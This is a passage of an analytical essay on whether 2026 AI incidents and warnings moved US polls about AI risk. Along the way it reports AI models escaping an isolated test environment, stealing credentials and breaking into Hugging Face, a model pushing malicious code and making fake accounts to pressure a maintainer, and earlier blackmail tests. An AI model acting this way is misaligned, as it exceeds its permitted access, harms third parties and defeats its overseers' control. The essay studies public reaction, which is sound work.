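| Think AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% |
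| – aged 18 to 29 | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
| – aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 20% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% | 79% |
| – aged 18 to 29 | 62% | 75% |

The eight-point rise in the first row is probably not due to chance. Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the change would be about five points. Under the same assumptions, the four-point fall in trust would be within its margin of error.

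Gallup's article gives the years of the surveys but not the dates of the interviews. If Gallup finished its 2025 interviews before late May, the rise spans the whole period of the blackmail disclosures, along with months of other AI news, possibly including Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos. If the interviews came after the system card, Americans rated AI more favourably soon after the blackmail headlines than they had in 2023. Neither case would show that the tests caused the rise, but the second would make a large immediate effect on opinion very unlikely.

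Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, while the figure for all adults was still well below its 2023 level. Whatever was worrying young people probably began before the blackmail tests could have had much effect. Jobs are a more obvious explanation. The share of young adults who expected AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026.

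A fall in trust alongside a rise in perceived harm would fit people updating their views better than it would fit cynicism. But Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets as well as Anthropic, and a young person who suspects that an employer will replace him with a chatbot would give the same answers. The article also reports that 70% of Americans now consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but this figure does not show how many of them had heard of the blackmail tests.

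## Did opinion move after the escaped agents and insider warnings of 2026?

Critics of the blackmail tests had pointed out that nobody had seen models act that way outside a laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company's servers, and in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. But answers to the two questions about AI's harm that pollsters had asked before and repeated in September changed by only two or three points, within the margin of error.

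### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had weakened the safeguards that normally stop a model from writing attack code. OpenAI meant the test environment to be isolated from the internet, but the models found a way out and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

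The table combines dates from that article, from Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which relays Reuters reporting, and from Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The models begin to escape from the test environment |
| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face and reach the database that holds the solutions; Hugging Face shuts them out |
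| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on one of its own internal systems and starts cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, hears that they are already cancelled, and realises that its models were the intruders |
| 21 | OpenAI confirms this publicly |

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its machines and that the intruder had then collected credentials and moved between groups of servers over a weekend. The company did not know which model had carried out the attack. It supposed that someone had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used one that anyone can download. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

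The damage was small. The intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

For five days, people who followed the news read about an unknown attacker who used AI. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. A day later, the coverage was about a company that had lost control of its own models.

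### Runaway agent, poor containment or publicity stunt?

Fortune (2026) wrote on 22 July that OpenAI had "disclosed something terrifying", and called the incident a warning shot. Other outlets mostly wrote that the technology had broken out or acted on its own. Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who thought the agent had simply cheated at its task, rejected the word "rogue". But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defended the word to Stokel-Walker. He meant that the model's behaviour had veered far from what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish a test. He did not think the model had developed malicious goals.

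Others emphasized OpenAI's carelessness. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, noted that OpenAI said it had now added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, and inferred that it had lacked this before. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, called the testing normal but thought OpenAI should have isolated the test environment. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the company "completely reckless" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. In the same article, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that talk of a rogue AI lets a company blame its failed experiment on the model.

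These two readings are compatible, since the AI may be dangerous and the company negligent. As with Sydney, though, someone who blames only the company may trust it less without becoming more afraid of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, was worried about the technology too. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he expected more incidents of this kind and saw no guarantee that future models would be unable to do the same.

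Some cynics thought OpenAI had arranged or exploited the affair. A user of the social network Bluesky told the journalist Casey Newton that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". In Platformer, Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called this claim ridiculous.

The order of disclosure is strong evidence that OpenAI did not stage the breach. To stage it, OpenAI would have had to let its victim announce the news first, with no mention of OpenAI, and then wait five days while journalists wrote about an unknown attacker. It would also have had to either deliberately break into a company capable of investigating the attack, or have Hugging Face report to law enforcement a crime that it knew to be fake. Willison adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. Only OpenAI can vouch for what its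 staff knew before 20 July, but Hugging Face's post is public and dated, and the company plainly did not know who the attacker was when it wrote the post.

The milder accusation is that OpenAI had a real accident and then advertised it. The order of events cannot refute this, since a company can discover an accident first and then use it for publicity. Hutchins thought the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, said that both companies came out of it looking great. OpenAI's title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident", gives them some support because it doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

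There is also evidence that the incident hurt OpenAI's business. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that Sam Altman said the company had paused training afterwards, which would delay products and reduce profits. Alexander said he would "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed the pause for some other reason. The company also said that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never planned to sell and had deactivated. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was a product, and even an embarrassing accident can make a product look powerful. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident, which counts against the idea that it was a publicity campaign.

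Hugging Face also had an interest in how the story was told, because it benefits when people favour downloadable models. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts describing GLM-5.2's "heroic stand". Alexander pointed out that the model had only examined the records afterwards and had failed to identify the culprit. A true story can serve both companies' interests, which is one reason that asking who benefits is a poor way to find out whether something happened.

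Some people did change their minds. On the day of OpenAI's statement, a user of a privacy forum wrote that they had been "underestimating the amount of damage a misaligned model could do". Judging from Alexander's reply, the economist Tyler Cowen was reassured because the actual harm was slight. Alexander compared this to a patient with early-stage cancer who notices only a mild cough and decides that cancer is not so bad. He is right that the first case is little evidence about the worst one, but it is some evidence about the typical case. Cowen's view would become more reasonable if many agents escaped and did equally little damage.

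The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident that July. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. As with OpenAI's test, the model had internet access and reduced safeguards. In October, the institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. The usual accusation of marketing does not fit this case, because the institute is a government body with no model to sell and was reporting its own mistake.

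### September's warnings and who noticed them

In the weeks after the breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing The Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it shortly after it appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it through their corporate accounts. The letter was fairly cautious, since it asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt.

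On 8 September, Jacob Coxon warned much more bluntly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who had written the 2023 post about Bing's misaligned chatbot and now worked at Anthropic, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. By mid-September, company leaders were openly asking for slower development so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed this, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

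Unlike with the Mythos announcement, a poll measured how many people had noticed these warnings. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. Some 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. By comparison, only half of adults had heard at least something about chatbots in February 2023.

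The 69% figure is probably somewhat too high. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question did not mention Coxon or the breach, so anyone who had read an article about safety standards could have answered yes. But even if half of those people were exaggerating, about a third of adults had followed the story, so a lack of publicity is not a good explanation for a weak reaction.

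### What the repeated questions show

Several of the best surveys came too early to measure the reaction. Pew finished its interviews in June, and Annenberg finished its second survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI confirmed its part in the breach.

Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. In September, 39% said negative, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is

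$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{1277}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{1277}}\approx 0.038$$

The estimated change is three points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +6.8. Two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time even if opinion had not moved. They would also have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real three-point change. A small rise is therefore quite plausible, but a ten-point jump is not.

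Comparing September with August also cannot measure the effect of the breach, because OpenAI had confirmed it in July. The March to July results matter more for that purpose. Reuters reported that September's 39% was the highest figure so far, but did not say how much lower the earlier figures were.

If the whole three-point rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the companies' warnings, about one in 23 of them, on balance, would have switched to a negative view. Even at the top of the interval, only one in ten would have.

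Quinnipiac has a longer comparison, and the breach happened between its two latest polls. It asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed". The share expecting more good stayed at 34%.

| Share of US adults who | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change in points | 95% interval |
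|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | −0.8 to +6.8 |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | −5.7 to +1.7 |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | +7.3 to +14.7 |

The Quinnipiac intervals are calculated as if every poll had 1,397 respondents, the number in the March poll. All three intervals would be wider if they accounted for weighting. Based on the second row, a large rise between March and September is very unlikely, at least on this question.

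The last row shows the large change, which was complete before the breach. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the eleven-point rise in March, along with growing majorities who feared that AI would take away their jobs and hurt education. Answers to other questions that Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated over the same eleven months also became more pessimistic. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, while the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. This suggests that some of the new pessimists had previously had no opinion rather than an optimistic one.

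Gallup's eight-point rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good also came earlier. Gallup conducted its 2026 interviews from 4 to 11 May, according to Roser's (2026) comparison of surveys for Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Both pollsters therefore found Americans becoming considerably more negative about AI before any agent had broken into Hugging Face. The blackmail disclosures fall within Quinnipiac's eleven-month period, but so do months of worry about jobs and data centres.

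YouGov's evidence points more towards a continuing rise. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports on a poll of 18 to 21 September. In the week of the September warnings, YouGov also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. If British worry did rise that month, the warnings would be a more likely explanation, and American quarrels over data centres and the midterm elections a less likely one. But "increasingly" could describe a rise over several years rather than a change that week.

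YouGov has also asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. This question is much closer to Coxon's warning than one about daily life. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, MarketingProfs reported, but YouGov found it rising again after March 2025.

By 2026 the change depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures:

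| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals' concern rose by 19 points while conservatives' hardly moved, so the warnings of these three years may have persuaded liberals much more. Liberals may also have come to fear AI partly because they distrust the president, who has refused to slow it down and has called warnings about it a "hoax". Since the first figures are from 2023, the comparison cannot show how much of the rise came after July 2026, though the renewed increase in 2025 suggests that some of it came before.

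People's feelings about AI may have changed more than their judgements. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The second survey came just after the breach, but the two surveys were more than eighteen months apart, and people have many reasons besides escaped agents to be angry about AI.

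### Why single polls looked so dramatic

Headlines in September 2026 suggested more fear of AI than the polling they described. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described what was probably the same poll and reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which people can do without being terrified.

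CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The table gives the results of other polls from September and October.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
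| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How much risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | 33% high risk |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
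| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The first two rows show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but two weeks later only 33% told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably be concerned without calling the risk high. Quinnipiac's question is also especially easy to agree with, because it refers to what future systems "could potentially" do.

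Roser goes slightly too far in concluding from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. Most probably do, but the "somewhat concerned" half of that group may include people who have hardly thought about it and would feel foolish telling an interviewer that they were unconcerned about human extinction. Similarly, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few people would probably call that unimportant in any year.

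A majority of Americans had also expressed such fears in a poll more than three years before the breach. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The wording was different, so the 73% in September 2026 does not show a twelve-point rise.

The results on pace are even less surprising given earlier polls. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, presented AP-NORC's finding that 64% held this view alongside news of company leaders calling for a slowdown. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported 63% in February, five months before the breach, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in its poll of 9 to 11 May.

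The polls are not comparable enough to show that opinion on pace rose by one point between February and October, or that it fell by seven between May and October. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure. Without them, its "too quickly" share would have been 63 out of 84, or 75%, eleven points above AP-NORC's figure. Differences like this are probably larger than any effect of the September warnings. The October result shows that most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, but it is not evidence that Coxon or the escaped agents had persuaded them.

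Fear of extinction could still have grown without changing the answers to the two repeated questions. Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's "day-to-day lives", and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may expect it to remain helpful day to day while also fearing that AI could one day cause a disaster. Few respondents are likely to have had extinction in mind when they answered. As with Pew's question, people who already gave the most negative answer could not show that their fear had grown.

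The repeated questions therefore put an upper limit on how much Americans' overall view of AI can have changed, but they are weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe. YouGov's series is the best evidence on that fear, and shows that it has risen substantially among liberals since 2023.

Quinnipiac asked Americans in September, after the breach and two months of news about escaped agents, which concerned them more: humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents. 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. The 33% may have been lower before July, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

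### Did any rise last into the autumn?

ABC's October poll does not by itself show that opinion worsened after September, because both the negative and positive shares were higher than in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In September, 39% had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI's impact was negative and 11% that it was positive.

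The results differ because half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer, while nearly everyone in ABC's poll chose a side. Among those who took a side, 78% (39 out of 50) were negative in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, compared with 58% (57 out of 99) in ABC's October poll. People who hesitate when they are allowed to may lean towards "good" when they have to choose, so the lower October share does not show that Americans had warmed to AI.

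ABC's poll also found that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. The July breach by OpenAI's models may have added to the worry about hacking, but so may news coverage of Mythos finding software flaws and decades of attacks by ordinary hackers. Without results from the same question in the spring, nobody can separate these causes.

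ABC and AP-NORC asked different questions from the ones Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated in September, so their polls cannot show whether the possible three-point rise lasted. The most recent poll in Roser's comparison of high-quality surveys, which he published on 16 November, is ABC's from 9 to 13 October. The available polls cover only the first few weeks after the September warnings, when any negative effect on Americans' views of AI should have been close to its strongest.

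## What do experiments and accidents show about the effect of alarming information?

The autumn 2026 polls do not show why Americans' overall view of AI changed so little after the summer's alarms. People may have heard about the escaped agents without finding them frightening, or they may have missed the story. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher controls who reads what. Most of the experiments below found that alarming material made people more worried, at least for the few minutes before they answered the questions. The researchers did not question the same people again weeks later, so the best evidence on how long such worry lasts comes from an older case, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

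### What random assignment adds and loses

Suppose a poll found that people who had read about the Hugging Face breach feared AI more than people who had not. The reading might have caused the fear, fearful people might read more about AI, or some other factor might explain both. Randomly assigning people to read about the breach rules out the last two explanations.

The drawback is that experimenters make people pay attention and often drop those who don't. Hou and colleagues, whose packet of alarming articles lowered readers' opinion of AI, excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Researchers in another experiment ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article.

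Participants also usually see one side of an argument, with no other news competing for their attention. They answer before a friend can dispute the story.

### Articles, headlines and an invented saboteur

In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. The articles were about 400 words long and covered the same topics. On education, for example, the first described personalised teaching, and the second described the risk that students might never learn to write. Respondents then rated AI's likely impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, on a scale from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive).

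The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. Reading about the risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and lowered trust in science to solve problems. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

This experiment used the 30-second rule, which could apply only to people who had an article to read. If hurried people are less worried than patient ones, the rule alone would make both groups of readers look more worried than the group with no article. Comparing the two groups of readers avoids this problem because the rule applied to both, and the gap between them was 1.2 points. An alarming article can clearly change what people say about AI, but this one was about medical errors, surveillance and schools, not about models that blackmail people or escape from tests.

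Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity draw attention away from its present harms. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would match in tone.

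The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without that correction, three or four results would probably have looked significant even if the headlines had no effect.

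Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction, but in the larger third experiment they raised it by an estimated 0.11 points. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the catastrophic ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention. That is right, because a person can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a government office has to divide its budget.

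Neither experiment showed people a report of an AI system misbehaving. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) came closer, with a fictional incident. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company computers so that it could blame the damage for its unfinished work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave badly, for example by doing something illegal after an authority had told them not to.

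Among the 374 people who read about a chatbot, the sabotage raised the average rating of all chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, where higher was worse. Ratings of human assistants also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two rises could have been due to chance. In a second experiment with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. This time, people who read about a bad AI thought worse of all AIs, but people who read about a bad human did not think worse of humans in general.

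| What people read | Compared with | What they rated | Effect | Effect as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks | No article | AI's impact, 1–7 | −0.80 | 13% |
| Article on AI's benefits | No article | AI's impact, 1–7 | +0.40 | 7% |
| Existential-risk headlines, February 2024 | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | 7% |
| Existential-risk headlines, June 2024 | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.25 | 6% |
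| Existential-risk headlines, June 2024 | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–10 | +0.31 | 3% |
| Story of a chatbot that sabotages its office | Story of a chatbot that does its job | How likely chatbots are to act immorally, 1–7 | +1.19 | 20% |

The story of a single misdeed had the largest effect in the table, although the questions differed too much for a strict ranking. People who have just read about a dishonest chatbot will have it in mind when they are then asked whether chatbots are dishonest. They also had no company to blame, whereas after the Hugging Face breach, anyone inclined to excuse the technology could blame OpenAI for a leaky test environment.

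The experiment by Hou and colleagues offers tentative evidence that alarm about AI does not automatically become anger at its makers. Before and after reading an alarming packet, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. The data favoured little or no change in where they ranked users and developers, even though the same readers now thought worse of AI's effect on society. But a ranking measures only relative responsibility, so it would not detect readers blaming all three more.

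### Before-and-after studies, and the Harvard talk

Several studies measured opinion before and after people saw alarming material, without a comparison group. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, gave each of 350 Americans one of seven news items to read or watch. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

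Those rises in concern are two to five times the 0.31 points that Hoes and Gilardi measured on a similar scale. Whole articles and videos probably persuade more than headlines do, and concern may be easier to raise than a judgement of what AI can do. But part of the gap may come from the method, since people who get the same question twice can guess what the researcher hopes to see.

The Existential Risk Observatory also suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants ranked AI higher among likely causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, compared with around 30% after items from Fox News. However, only 50 people saw each item, and the items made different arguments, so the outlet may not explain the difference. Testing the effect of trust would require showing people the same article under two mastheads.

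Before they saw anything, 12.3% of the April participants named AI when asked for three events that could cause human extinction, up from 6.9% in December 2022. Sydney's threats and the spread of ChatGPT both came between the two surveys, and the researchers tentatively attributed the rise to the spread of ChatGPT.

The Harvard event in March 2026 had the same design, with a live speaker. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had a turn at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed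 largely unimpeded.

Kestin and Soares reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was because the researchers coded each range by its midpoint. An answer of "40–60%" counted as 50% and the next range up as 70%, so the median could not fall between those two numbers. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

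Newcomers to the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The newcomers' larger increase is what one would expect if people were responding to the arguments, since the others already knew more of them. All the groups started from similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the difference. The expert row reflects two people lowering their estimates, and means very little. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose minds had just changed might have felt that they had not known much before.

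A separate experiment found shifts in the same direction among AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts who read short texts on AI safety became slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned and slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

The Harvard result is a poor guide to how the public would respond. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. The matched results also leave out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey did not change their minds,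 the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Without a control group, it is unclear what caused even that rise. The arguments may have persuaded people, or they may have felt it rude to say they were unmoved after an hour of warnings, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Both authors had also been on stage, and Soares had a book to sell and an institute whose purpose is to make this case. They acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social pressure, and they include the unflattering result for experts. Even so, the study deserves little weight because its audience was already sympathetic and it had no control group. Surveying a second audience that heard a talk on an unrelated subject would have made it considerably stronger.

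### Which warnings do people find convincing?

Campaigners test alarming messages for a different reason, to find out which ones will make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 random sets of four. In each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

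This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to finish last even if they all work. It also measures what people think would move them, which is only loosely related to what does. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad result could change its average considerably. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

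According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They presumably did not want their gravest concern to do worst, which makes the finding more credible.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. If it were the usual response, headlines about extinction should leave readers no more worried than before, or even less worried, but Hoes and Gilardi found that readers became more worried. The two results are compatible if people become slightly more likely to believe in the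 catastrophe but still cannot see what a petition would do about it, whereas they can easily picture losing a job.

Another explanation is that in October 2025 the catastrophe still sounded like a film plot. Focus groups held on 28 and 29 July 2026 give this some support. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each point. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

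In a second round on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Conservatives had the most room to change, since the executives had not convinced them.

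If incidents persuade people who are unmoved by chief executives' warnings, that would help explain why years of such warnings had so little visible effect. A break-in is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than a prediction. But the evidence is only suggestive. The memo reports no group sizes or dial scores, so "sizable" is the firm's own word. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it ran the rounds weeks apart.

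The firm also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. Dropping Musk, Altman and Amodei might have won over some conservatives even if nothing had taken their place. In a focus group, one person's horror can also influence how everyone else reacts.

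Engagious's purpose matters too, because it was looking for the most persuasive case for safety rules and concluded that it had found one. It also tested a script from the optimists' side and judged its arguments weak. Someone who followed the breach in the news, however, would have seen several competing explanations.

One detail in the memo may matter more than the persuasion. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face breach before they entered the room, although OpenAI had confirmed its part three or four weeks earlier. A few focus groups cannot show how many Americans had missed the story, but they make it easier to reconcile the experiments with the flat polls. The change that a poll could detect is roughly

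$$\text{change in the poll}=s\times e\times r$$

where $s$ is the share of people who took the story in, $e$ is its effect on them, and $r$ is the part of that effect that remains when the pollster calls. Suppose that a third of adults took a story in, that it moved them by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as the existential headlines did, and that half the effect had worn off. The average would rise by 0.04 points. If answers typically vary by about one point from person to person, the margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,300 people would be 0.08. The polls would usually miss a change that small, even though the story had worked on the people who read it.

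The first two numbers in that example have some basis, but the figure of one half is a guess. A researcher could test it with a simple experiment, showing a random half of a panel an accurate report of the breach and questioning the whole panel again after a month.

### A death in Tempe

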